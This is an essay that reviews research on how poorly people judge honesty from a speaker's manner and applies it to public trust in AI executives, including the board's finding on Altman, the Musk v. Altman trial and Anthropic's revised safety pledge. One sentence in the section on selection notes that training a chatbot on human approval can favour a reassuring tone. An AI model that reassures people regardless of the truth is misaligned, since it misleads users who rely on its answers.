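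In *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023) analyzed more than 45,000 judgments to estimate how much of the variation depends on who is judging. Differences between judges accounted for less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy. They accounted for 12% of the variation in whether people chose "lie" or "truth", because some people are habitually more trusting than others, and 46% of the variation in confidence. Who made a judgment is therefore strongly related to how sure they felt, but has almost no relation to whether they were right. A viewer's certainty that Altman is sincere, or that he isn't, may only reflect how certain that viewer usually is.

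The individual statement mattered more, accounting for 21% of the variation in accuracy. Most of that came from whether the statement was a truth or a lie, as one would expect if people tend to believe truths and lies alike.

Luck can easily make someone look like a gifted lie detector. In a typical experiment in Bond and DePaulo's review, about 41 observers judge 16 statements each. If every observer had the same skill and got 54% right in the long run, about 7% of them, or three people in the average study, would still get 12 or more of the 16 right. Those three would probably score lower on a new set of statements.

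### Professionals and training

People whose jobs expose them to lies are no better at judging honesty. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which experts, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, judged the same statements as non-experts. The experts did slightly worse, but the difference was negligible. Across the whole literature, experts were right 54.5% of the time and non-experts 53.3%, but the gap vanished after the reviewers adjusted for other differences between the studies. Experts were more suspicious, calling 52% of statements truthful, compared with 56% for non-experts.

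Years of practice don't help because practice teaches little without feedback. A detective who believes a false alibi may never find out it was false. Ekman, the psychologist who emphasizes leaked emotion, also lists poor feedback among the reasons people miss lies.

Training has the same limitation as experience. Teaching observers which cues go with lying has helped a little or not at all. A possible reason, based on the lens model, is that observers already weight the cues about right. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which real training slightly improved performance, but so did bogus training in cues unrelated to lying, so the trainees may have just tried harder.

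Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, tested whether knowing the right cues helps people spot lies. They asked 246 people whether liars' accounts contain more or less of 17 features, such as contradictions and detail. Participants answered an average of 5.5 correctly. About 60%, for example, thought liars correct themselves more, while research indicates that they do so less. Each participant then judged eight accounts of an upsetting personal experience, four of them invented.

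Participants correctly judged 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, an average of 49%, which is no better than chance. Those who knew more about the valid cues rated true accounts as slightly more credible (a correlation of .14), but did not rate invented ones differently. Knowledge also correlated with correct verdicts on true accounts at .12, just short of statistical significance. Whether participants watched, listened to or read the accounts made no difference. Bogaard and colleagues had found the same pattern for truths in an earlier study, and they describe the new one as a partial replication.

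Knowledge might plausibly help only with truths, because most valid verbal cues are signs of a genuine account. Someone who knows them can recognize a genuine account, but invented stories don't all fail in the same way. Still, a correlation of .14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and participants' beliefs were so often wrong that few had much knowledge to use. The study did not train anyone, so a long course might still do more. The National Communication Association, a body of US communication scholars, also holds that training people in nonverbal communication helps little.

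### Behavior detection at US airports

The US government tried training observers on a large scale. From fiscal year 2007, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, used behavior detection officers to watch people at airports for signs that they might be dangerous. Officers could refer passengers who showed those signs for extra screening. By 2013 the program had cost about $900 million.

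The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its report *Aviation Security* (2013) examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people detect deception from behavior at chance or slightly better. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said some of the behavioral signs were subjective. The rate at which officers referred passengers varied significantly between airports. This could be because the passengers differed, or because officers, like the observers in Volz's study, differ in how readily they suspect people.

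A 2011 study by the program's parent department found that officers were more likely than random selection to identify high-risk passengers, such as people with fraudulent documents. But the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, and airports joined the study at different times, so GAO judged the results inconclusive. The department disputed GAO's analysis and rejected its advice to limit funding.

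A defender could also fairly object that the 400 studies are a poor test of the program, because they are about lying and a dangerous passenger may not have lied to anyone. But TSA then had several years to find better evidence. It cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and in 2017 gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO found that 175 were not valid evidence for any specific sign, and that the other three supported eight of the 36. TSA ended the program in fiscal 2017 and began moving the officers into ordinary screening. GAO's work showed that TSA had relied on the signs for a decade without good evidence, though it did not show that the signs were useless.

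### Whether laboratory lies are too trivial

The objection that laboratory lies are too trivial applies to studies of observers as well as studies of cues. In Hartwig and Bond's later review, high stakes barely changed how well formulas detected lies, but people might still respond to serious lies in ways that formulas don't.

In 20 studies that varied the speaker's motivation, Bond and DePaulo found that observers distinguished lies from truths slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, when the speaker had a reason to succeed. Across all studies, accuracy was nearly the same for unmotivated speakers (53.4%) and motivated ones (53.9%). Researchers have also tested people on lies by murderers, lies to lovers and lies in criminal interrogations, and Bond and DePaulo report accuracy within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies in general.

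A fully realistic test is hard to build. The National Communication Association lists three conditions for one: the researchers must know for certain what is true, the speakers must choose for themselves whether to lie, and they must care whether they are believed. These conditions conflict because researchers gain certainty mostly by controlling what happens. For example, in the videos that Stel and colleagues used, researchers had told each speaker whether to take $100 from an envelope, and all the speakers then denied taking it under questioning. The researchers knew who was lying only because the speakers had not made that choice themselves.

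Bond and DePaulo have a different worry, that the experiments remove much of what people use to catch lies in ordinary life. Observers must decide at once, usually without knowing what the speaker stands to gain. When people describe a lie they discovered, they rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. The experiments also make everyone lie, including people who hardly ever do, so observers can't benefit from noticing who is habitually honest.

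## Speakers who seem honest whether or not they lie

Observers barely differ in how well they catch lies, but speakers may differ a lot in how readily people believe them. Timothy Levine calls a speaker's general believability "honest demeanor" and reports in *Deception and Deception Detection* that it has little to do with whether the speaker is honest. If so, observers will keep believing certain liars and doubting certain honest people, and the 54% average conceals both of these systematic errors.

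### Sorting speakers by believability

The main support for this idea is *Sender Demeanor* (2011), by Levine and seven colleagues. Their speakers came from a cheating game, which the philosopher Peter Graham describes in detail in *Deception detection research*. A student arrived for what looked like a federally funded study of teamwork and played a trivia game, for $5 or $10 per correct answer, with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. After the second question, someone called the experimenter away to deal with an emergency at home, and the partner pointed out that the answers were in a folder in the room and suggested looking at them. After the game, another experimenter interviewed the student on camera and asked about cheating.

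In the first version, 30 of 126 students cheated, and 18 of them denied it. The usual objections to laboratory lies don't apply here, because nobody had told the students to lie and they had broken a rule for money. Yet observers who watched the recordings correctly judged only 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones.

However, viewers tended to believe some speakers and doubt others, whether or not those speakers were lying. Levine and colleagues took recordings from both groups and had new viewers code the behavior. The believable speakers were confident and composed, friendly, and engaged in the conversation, and they gave plausible explanations. The doubted speakers avoided eye contact, were slow to answer, fidgeted, seemed tense, and sounded uncertain in tone and word choice. Their manner also changed over the course of the interview. By Levine's own definitions, one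 of these 11 features, giving plausible explanations, is content, not demeanor, so part of what makes a speaker believable could be a sound reason to believe them.

The researchers then sorted speakers by whether their manner matched the truth of what they said:

| | Seems honest | Seems dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | Matched: observers usually right | Mismatched: observers usually wrong |
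| Lies | Mismatched: observers usually wrong | Matched: observers usually right |

In five experiments, observers judged the honesty of matched and mismatched speakers. Graham reports that their accuracy was very high for the matched recordings and very low for the mismatched ones. In the experiment with the strongest effect, the type of speaker explained 98% of the variance in accuracy.

Suppose half the observers see matched speakers and half see mismatched ones, the two groups' average scores differ by *D*, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of *s*. The share of variance explained is *D*² / (*D*² + 4*s*²), which reaches 98% only when *D* is 14 times *s*. If *s* were five percentage points, the groups' averages would have to be 70 points apart. A share of 98% means that an observer's score depended almost entirely on which speakers the researchers had chosen.

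The experiments show that new observers react to the speakers the same way earlier observers did. Levine writes in *Research Highlights (older stuff)* that this holds across audiences and even across cultures. The experiments don't show that demeanor explains 98% of people's accuracy in ordinary life. The researchers picked speakers from the two extremes, and people whom earlier observers had misjudged were likely to be misjudged again, so a large part of the result follows from the selection.

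That agreement matters for public figures because a million viewers who find an executive sincere have all responded to the same manner. If it misleads one of them, it probably misleads most, so their shared impression is weaker evidence of honesty than it may seem. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine describes mismatched speakers as "smooth and seamless liars" and awkward honest people, and predicts that gut feeling will help observers judge matched speakers and mislead them about mismatched ones. But an observer who doesn't already know the truth can't tell which kind of speaker he is watching.

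### A few transparent liars

If seeming honest were unrelated to being honest, the errors would cancel out and observers would score 50%. Levine attributes the extra four points to a small proportion of people who lie so badly that nearly everyone catches them. Graham describes people who blush bright red, laugh uncontrollably or can't finish the sentence.

A simple model can estimate how many such people there must be for Levine's explanation to hold. Suppose a share *q* of liars always give themselves away, and observers believe everyone else at the same rate *b*, lying or not. Observers then correctly judge *b* of the truths and *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) of the lies. With equal numbers of each, their overall accuracy is ½(1 + *qb*). For this to equal 54%, *qb* must be .08. Observers in Bond and DePaulo's review believed 61% of truths, which makes *q* about .13, or roughly one liar in eight.

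But the average alone can't confirm Levine's explanation, because it would also be 54% if every liar were slightly less believable than every truth-teller and nobody were transparent. Results for individual speakers could distinguish the two accounts. If Levine is right, a few liars should fool almost nobody, while the rest should be believed as often as honest people.

Levine's account also implies that lies should be harder to catch outside the laboratory. Graham points out that lying is usually a choice, and people who know they are bad at it may avoid it. Experiments that assign people to lie include these bad liars.

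### Speakers or statements

Each student in the cheating game gave only one interview, about a single incident, so the recordings can't show whether a student who lied badly is a poor liar in general or just lied badly that time. Answering that requires several statements from each speaker.

Volz and colleagues had such data, described in *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?* (Young, 2023). Eighty students and staff at Miami University had each made four short videos. In two they talked about someone they liked, once truthfully and once pretending to dislike them. In the other two they talked about someone they disliked, again once truthfully and once not. Almost 3,000 participants each judged 16 videos.

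The participants judged correctly about 51% of the time, believing 71% of the truths and 69% of the lies. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* found that accuracy varied with the message but not with the speaker. Messages explained 21% of the variation, and all but about four of those percentage points came from whether the message was true.

This fits poorly with the idea of transparent liars, but it is not a decisive test. By the model above, believing 71% of truths and 69% of lies implies that only about 3% of the lies were transparent. That would be about two speakers in 80, too few to have much effect on an estimate of how much speakers vary. The data do count against a rate of one transparent liar in eight among speakers of this kind.

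A speaker's credibility is how often observers believe the speaker overall, and a speaker's transparency is how much more often they believe the speaker's truths than the speaker's lies. If observers believe one speaker 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, whether or not the speaker is lying, they will be right half the time about each when truths and lies are equally common, just as trusting and cynical observers get the same score. Two speakers can therefore differ greatly in credibility even though people judge them equally accurately, so a finding that accuracy doesn't depend on the speaker is compatible with Levine's theory of honest demeanor.

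Young reports that some speakers were more likely to be believed whether or not they were telling the truth, as Levine would predict. The more damaging result is that Young found this effect to be very small.

In an experiment by Levine et al. (2021), 50 people each answered eight short questions, on topics such as a favorite vacation destination or a parent's occupation, and lied in four of the answers. Everyone judged everyone else, which produced 19,348 usable judgments. Accuracy averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of three points between judges and eight points between speakers. Listeners believed a speaker 63% of the time on average, also with a standard deviation of eight points between speakers. But each speaker's figure is an average of only eight answers, so some of that spread comes from the answers and some from chance. Earlier estimates, including one that speakers vary about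 seven times as much as judges, have the same weakness, because researchers had not separated differences between speakers from differences between messages.

The speakers in the Miami videos were also all young adults, and many studied psychology. Attractiveness and social skill affect credibility, and Volz and colleagues acknowledge that both may have varied little among them. The sample could therefore understate how much more believable a practiced public speaker is than an average person.

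The evidence still allows for a mismatch between manner and truth. Volz and colleagues found that lies and truths by the same person differed in how easily observers judged them, as one would expect if a person seems sincere in one statement and evasive in the next. Levine's *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* had also allowed for this, describing cues as varying across people, situations and messages. The stronger claim, that believability is a large and stable trait, is in doubt. In the general population, believability may be a weak tendency that shows up clearly only at the extremes.

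A few speakers are a poor basis for conclusions about how well people judge honesty from demeanor. When Levine et al. simulated thousands of experiments by drawing judges and speakers at random from their data, they found that results from very few speakers were likely to be idiosyncratic, even with many judges. The median experiment in Bond and DePaulo's review had 16 speakers, while someone deciding whether to trust a particular executive is judging only one. If that executive's demeanor doesn't match their honesty, watching more footage may only make the observer more confident in the wrong judgment.

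### Honest people who seem dishonest

The writer Malcolm Gladwell illustrates the two errors with two cases, which Graham repeats. Bernie Madoff, who ran a Ponzi scheme that took in billions, seemed trustworthy and fooled even professional investigators. Amanda Knox, an American student whom Italian police suspected of murder, did not seem trustworthy. The physical evidence against her was weak or absent, but the police thought her manner showed guilt. She spent about four years in prison, and Italy's highest court later exonerated her. These cases show that the errors happen and can be serious, but not how common they are, because Gladwell chose the cases knowing their outcomes. Madoff also deceived his clients with years of reassuring account statements, not just his manner.

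Honest people can seem dishonest because they fear being disbelieved. Graham's example is Desdemona in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who is so nervous when she truthfully denies an affair that she looks like a liar. A disability that the listener doesn't know about can have the same effect. Levine, who is dyslexic, sometimes transposes things, and a listener could easily mistake the resulting error for a slip in an invented story.

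Graham cites a field study of encounters between the police and the public, which found that frequent smiles, speech disruptions, averted gaze and hand gestures did not indicate involvement in crime. People varied greatly in how often they did these things, and some do them habitually. An officer who treats these behaviors as signs of guilt will mostly pick out people with a certain manner, and will suspect the same people each time he meets them.

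These errors accumulate for honest speakers who strike most listeners as evasive, because they will face the same doubt from employers, investors and journalists.

### How leaders are chosen

By the time someone becomes chief executive of a large company, the board, investors and reporters have all formed impressions of them. If these groups favor people who seem credible, others will rarely get the job, so most of the chief executives the public sees will seem credible.

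Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 200 people want to lead companies and half of them would be honest in the job. If 70 of the 100 honest candidates seem sincere, and 60 of the 100 dishonest ones do, then seeming sincere is slight evidence of honesty. Boards that hire only from the 130 who seem sincere are choosing from a group that is 54% honest, about four percentage points better than choosing at random. But everyone in that group seems sincere, so an observer who meets one of them learns nothing more about their honesty from their manner. Someone who thinks a chief executive is probably honest because the company hired a good candidate, and also because the executive seems sincere, is counting the same weak evidence twice.

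The same thing happens with height in professional basketball. Height greatly affects whether a person can play at that level, but among professionals it is a much weaker predictor of who is better, because most short players have already been screened out.

Selection could also make the problem worse. Graham argues that people with an honest manner learn that they can get away with lying and so may lie more often, while those who get caught give it up. If, as a result, 80 of the 100 dishonest candidates seemed sincere, the boards would choose from 150 people, of whom only 47% were honest. The evidence that people with an honest manner lie more is indirect. Levine reports that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, but they aren't necessarily the people with the most convincing manner.

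The filter's strength depends on how much believability varies among speakers. If it follows a bell curve with the average and spread that Levine et al. measured, listeners would believe the top 2% of speakers at least 79% of the time, compared with 63% for the average speaker. The 79% figure is probably too high for a stable trait, because part of the spread comes from particular answers. If Volz and colleagues are right that speakers barely differ, boards have less to select for. But companies also teach people to seem sincere, which could produce the same uniformity. *Sincerity vs. honesty* notes that mass communication research has long indicated that an organization's spokesperson should exude sincerity during a scandal. This advice applies whether or not the organization is telling the truth. Training a chatbot on human approval can favor a reassuring tone, much as hiring can favor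 people who seem sincere.

The filter may be incomplete. Boards and investors also look at results, references and technical skill, and founders may never face a hiring committee. People who want to seem credible also don't always succeed. *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation* (DePaulo, 1992) suggests that would-be executives may care so much about sounding competent that their voices become less firm, or feel so sure they already sound confident that they don't try hard enough. So leaders should still vary in manner, and the argument implies only that this variation will be less informative than it is among people in general.

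#### Impressions and stock prices

Studies of executives test parts of this argument. In *Perceptions and Price*, Blankespoor, Hendricks and Miller (2017) examined whether investors pay more for a company's stock when its chief executive makes a good impression. Before a company first sells stock to the public, its managers present it to investors in a "roadshow". The researchers showed people 30-second clips of chief executives at these presentations, with the sound filtered so that the voice was audible but the words were not intelligible. Viewers rated how competent, trustworthy and attractive the executives seemed, and these ratings were combined into one score.

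Companies whose chief executives scored higher had higher prices when they proposed a price range, when they set the offer price, and at the end of the first day of trading. The relationship held after the researchers accounted for the usual determinants of a company's value, and it was stronger for companies with more uncertain prospects. Highly rated executives were also more likely to have prestigious banks handling the sale.

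This supports the first step of the selection argument, that people who come across well attract more money. But it is a correlation, and good companies may attract impressive managers in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The score also combines trustworthiness with competence and attractiveness, so the effect of seeming honest can't be isolated. The researchers did not test the argument's claim that better-rated executives need not be more honest.

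#### Auditors and fraud

In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) tested experienced auditors, whose work is to question what managers tell them, on statements chief executives had made during earnings calls with investors. The auditors judged statements from companies that had committed fraud less accurately than those from honest companies, as one would expect if dishonest executives sounded much like honest ones and auditors mostly believed both.

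The researchers told other auditors that deception can be revealed partly by signs of cognitive dissonance in speech, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs or self-image. With this instruction, the auditors were no longer worse at judging the fraudulent companies. They also became better at identifying the particular sentences that pointed to fraud, which general suspicion would not explain. So the executives' statements did contain some usable signs, and auditors without the instruction had been overlooking them or explaining them away. This result is more hopeful than most research on training, but it comes from one experiment on one kind of statement.

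#### The language of earnings calls

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, looked for signs of deception in word choice. They labeled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious enough correction to the accounts it had discussed. They trained statistical models to recognize these calls from the kinds of words that chief executives and finance chiefs used. On calls left out of the training data, the models did 6–16% better than random guessing and at least as well as models that used financial and accounting figures.

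Executives on the deceptive calls referred more to general knowledge, with phrases like "you know", and less to shareholder value. The chief executives also used more extremely positive words, such as "fantastic", and fewer words that express anxiety. This is nearly the opposite of the popular image of a nervous liar. An observer who trusted executives who sounded enthusiastic and unworried would have been slightly more likely to trust the deceptive ones.

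The finding both supports and limits the selection argument. Selection had not erased every difference, since the executives had all reached the top of their companies and their words still differed a little depending on whether the accounts were sound. But it took software and a large collection of calls to find the difference, and part of it ran against what listeners expect. The labels are also imperfect, because a later correction shows that the numbers were wrong, not whether the executive knew it at the time. Some executives who lied were probably never caught, and the models would have learned to treat their calls as honest.

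## Trust in the heads of AI companies

Investors can eventually compare what an executive said on an earnings call with the corrected accounts. The public can rarely check the heads of AI companies this way, but people still have opinions of them, usually low ones. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 59% of US adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found the same year that 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Pew's figure for November 2026 was similar, with 33% confident in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, but the questions differ too much to show a trend.

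This distrust can coexist with truth bias, which concerns single statements, so someone who distrusts tech leaders as a group may still find one convincing on screen. Looking at leaders about whom more evidence has come out helps show what a good judgment would need.

### The board's finding about Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced, without giving an example, that the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

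The directors were better placed to judge than any television viewer, because Altman had made the statements in question to them and they could compare notes with his executives. But they gave outsiders nothing to check. Ronan Farrow, a journalist who later investigated the firing, says in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors took what some of them now call bad legal advice and stopped answering calls. Even Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's main financial backer, couldn't find out what had happened. Investors fought to bring Altman back, much of the staff threatened to quit, and he returned within a week.

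Several of those investors told Farrow that they would have worried more if they had known what the claims were. They knew the accused man and found him persuasive, and the accusation gave no details, so they relied on their good impression of him. They also had a great deal of money at stake, though, and might have backed him anyway.

A committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and concluded that the board's announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons. They also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

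Both sides can cite this summary, but it doesn't settle whether Altman misled people. The board may have described its reasons accurately and still been wrong about him, and conduct that doesn't require a company to fire its chief executive may still include misleading people.

A full report might have cleared this up. Farrow says WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings, which surprised many legal experts because the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom had produced hundreds of published pages. Altman told the reporters he believed everyone who joined the board later had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge told them this was a lie, but Farrow says Altman may have been misinformed.

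### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spent about 18 months on it and spoken to more than 100 people. They also obtained memos that OpenAI staff had compiled, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board that fired Altman, and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

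In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that a majority of the reporters' sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, though the reporters found no single decisive document. Some of the alleged falsehoods were trivial. Colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion ping-pong player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman says the claim was probably a joke. Other allegations were serious, including that he concealed some of his financial interests and deceived board members and executives about a product's safety-testing requirements.

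By one participant's account, Altman called Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, into a room and accused them of working against him, naming another executive as his source. When that executive joined them and denied having said it, Altman denied having said it too. If the account is right, the contradiction came out only because two of the people he had spoken to were in the same room.

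The reporters' more than 100 interviews are not all independent evidence. Many of the sources know one another, some compete with Altman, and some may have formed their views from the same memos. Farrow also found that many people in the industry repeated lurid claims about Altman's private life as common knowledge. Rivals, including intermediaries of Elon Musk, had been promoting these claims, but the reporters found no evidence for them after months of checking. A belief can therefore be widespread among insiders without any evidence to support it. The allegations of lying are better supported, because colleagues wrote many of them down at the time and tied them to particular conversations.

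Altman's manner doesn't match the popular picture of a liar. Marantz describes it as low-key and thoughtful, and recalls someone calling him "the Michael Jordan of listening". Farrow's explanation is that Altman senses what the person across the table wants, says he wants it too, and often believes it as he says it. If that is right, an observer who could read sincerity perfectly would still be misled. Altman would seem sincere in each meeting, and the contradictions would appear only when people from different meetings compared what he had told them.

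### Altman's replies and the people who vouch for him

Altman does not accept that he is dishonest. He told the reporters that the trait his critics describe came from wanting to please people and avoid conflict, and that it had caused problems earlier in his career but he had largely moved past it. According to Farrow, some of Altman's own investors doubt that he has. Hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, Altman published a blog post calling the reporters' article "incendiary". In the post, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length, he wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of how he had handled the dispute with the old board, and he apologized to people he had hurt.

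Conflict aversion is a plausible explanation for the incompatible assurances. People who hate disappointing others make promises that can't all be kept, often without planning to deceive anyone. It explains much less about the alleged concealment of financial interests. The motive also makes little practical difference to a colleague who acted on one of the assurances.

Others at OpenAI speak well of Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified in 2026 that in all his direct experiences with Altman, "I feel that he's been honest with me," according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent the board a note detailing them. Taylor's testimony is stronger than a general endorsement because it refers to a document that someone could check. But he joined the board only after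 the events of November 2023.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and now runs a competitor. His lawsuit accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying its original mission for profit. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

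Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." According to DW, when Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Molo told him that wasn't the question and asked again, and Altman said, "I do not think so." OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers produced messages that appeared to show Musk trying to poach OpenAI's staff while he still sat on its board.

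Altman's first answer under cross-examination was indirect. A truthful witness whose lawyers had warned him against absolute statements could easily have answered the same way, and no liar would have answered yes, so a viewer who took the answer as a sign of evasion could be mistaken.

The Ninth Circuit's *Credibility of Witnesses*, a model jury instruction for civil trials in the western states, lets jurors consider a witness's manner along with memory, bias, interest in the outcome, and any other evidence that contradicted the testimony.

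The trial supplied plenty of other evidence. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, but testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. So his signature doesn't show that he had come to think Altman was honest, and the same may be true of other employees' signatures. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board had acted because of a pattern of behavior rather than a single cause.

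Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, paused for a long time in her video deposition when asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023. "Not always," she said. The pause could mean reluctance, care under oath or an effort to remember. Observers generally count a slow answer against the speaker, which here would mean doubting Murati. In a 2022 memo to Altman, also an exhibit, she complained of constant panic and chaos. The passages Reuters quotes are about how he managed people, not whether he told the truth.

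In closing, Molo told the jurors that OpenAI couldn't win if they didn't believe Altman. OpenAI won because the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they didn't have to say whether they believed Altman. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that they reached this finding after about two hours and that the judge adopted their advisory verdict as the court's own. The limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict form contained answers only to the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

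So the verdict is not evidence for or against Altman's honesty with Musk. It may reflect a little on Musk's honesty, since jurors had to decide when he knew or should have known about the conduct he complained of, but they could have decided that from dated documents without judging whether he was truthful. The memos and testimony are better evidence about Altman than the outcome is, though two opposing legal teams chose what to show.

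### Are the extinction warnings sincere?

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some critics thought the statement was a tactic, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the three men of lobbying for rules that would protect their companies from competition. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from such rules.

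Manner is not a useful guide to honesty here. Altman's calm admission of fear impressed lawmakers, but a skeptic could find it too relaxed for someone who thinks everyone might die. One would expect calm both from a salesman and from a man who has been discussing the idea for ten years. Gary Marcus's theory about Altman's upward glances doesn't help either.

Old statements are more useful than demeanor for judging honesty. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk to suggest a Manhattan Project for AI. So he didn't make up the danger for his Senate testimony in 2023. But by Marantz's account, he already had something to gain from such warnings in 2015. Musk, who had money, was afraid of AI, and so were many of the researchers Altman needed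 to recruit. According to many people Marantz spoke to, the pitch to them amounted to "I'm as scared as you are."

Amodei's early record is cleaner in this respect. In 2016, while at Google, he co-wrote a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents, five years before he had a safety-focused company to promote. The paper covers practical failures such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it shows a long-standing interest in safety but not when he began to worry about extinction.

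Private remarks can help in judging a speaker's honesty if the listener gives the speaker no reason to flatter. The recipient of the 2015 email did give its writer a reason. Comparing public and private statements made at the same time is more informative. In early 2026, Marantz says, Altman publicly backed Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its AI, while privately negotiating for the same contract. That episode isn't about extinction, but it is a reason to want to see private statements before accepting public ones.

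Critics of AI leaders most often point to their incentives, but incentives alone prove little. Marantz calls Altman's request for regulation a counterintuitively good sales pitch, because it set him apart from brasher executives whom the public had stopped trusting. Someone who really was afraid would have made the same request. Seeing what happens when the incentive changes is more useful. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman urged the Biden administration to regulate AI more heavily, then joined the push to accelerate as soon as President Trump took office. His blog posts went from warning that AI might wipe out humanity to predicting cures for cancer. Marantz concludes that "either you were lying then or you're lying now."

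Altman may have changed his mind. David Remnick, the editor of *The New Yorker*, suggested in the same conversation that new research might have reassured him. Marantz replied that Altman doesn't say so, and instead redefines the problem of aligning AI with human interests as something more like Instagram tempting people to waste time. The change is also incomplete. Altman wrote in April 2026 that fear of AI was justified, and told an industry event that September that the world was right to be afraid but should trust tech firms, according to The News International's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says world is 'right to be afraid'* (2026). On another occasion he regretted making the technology seem "scary", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*.

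Most likely, Altman's fear was real to some extent and he voices it more to some audiences than to others. It is harder to tell from anything he says how much the fear has ever affected his decisions.

### Anthropic's broken commitments

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company that would put safety first. In 2023 it published a policy committing it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard it had promised for such models to exclude certain attacks by its own staff. In February 2026, *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped the policy's central promise, to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone.

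Critics answer that competitors were always going to press ahead. They argue that a promise to stop matters only when stopping means losing something, so abandoning it to avoid that loss suggests that it never meant much. Some early supporters also understood Anthropic's leaders to have promised in private not to push the leading edge of AI capabilities, which the company has since done repeatedly. No such written promise has come to light, and people who heard the assurances disagree about how firm they were.

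Anthropic's defenders reply that changing one's mind isn't lying. The policy had allowed revisions with the board's approval from the start, and the company announced the changes publicly. This is a good defense against the charge of lying. Whether Amodei meant the promise in 2023 depends on what he expected then, and the best evidence would be that year's internal discussions of what a pause would involve. But the defense doesn't address whether the company kept its word. An employee who took a job because of the pledge, or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent, was relying on the company's conduct, which changed.

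If changed minds excuse Amodei, they should also excuse Altman's reversal on regulation. A change of mind can explain why someone promised one thing in 2023 and did another in 2026, but not why someone gave two people incompatible accounts in the same week. Most of the published criticism of Anthropic is that it said one thing and later did another, while many of the allegations against Altman are that he gave people conflicting accounts at the same time. If true, those allegations are a better reason to treat the two men differently than that Amodei seems earnest and Altman smooth.

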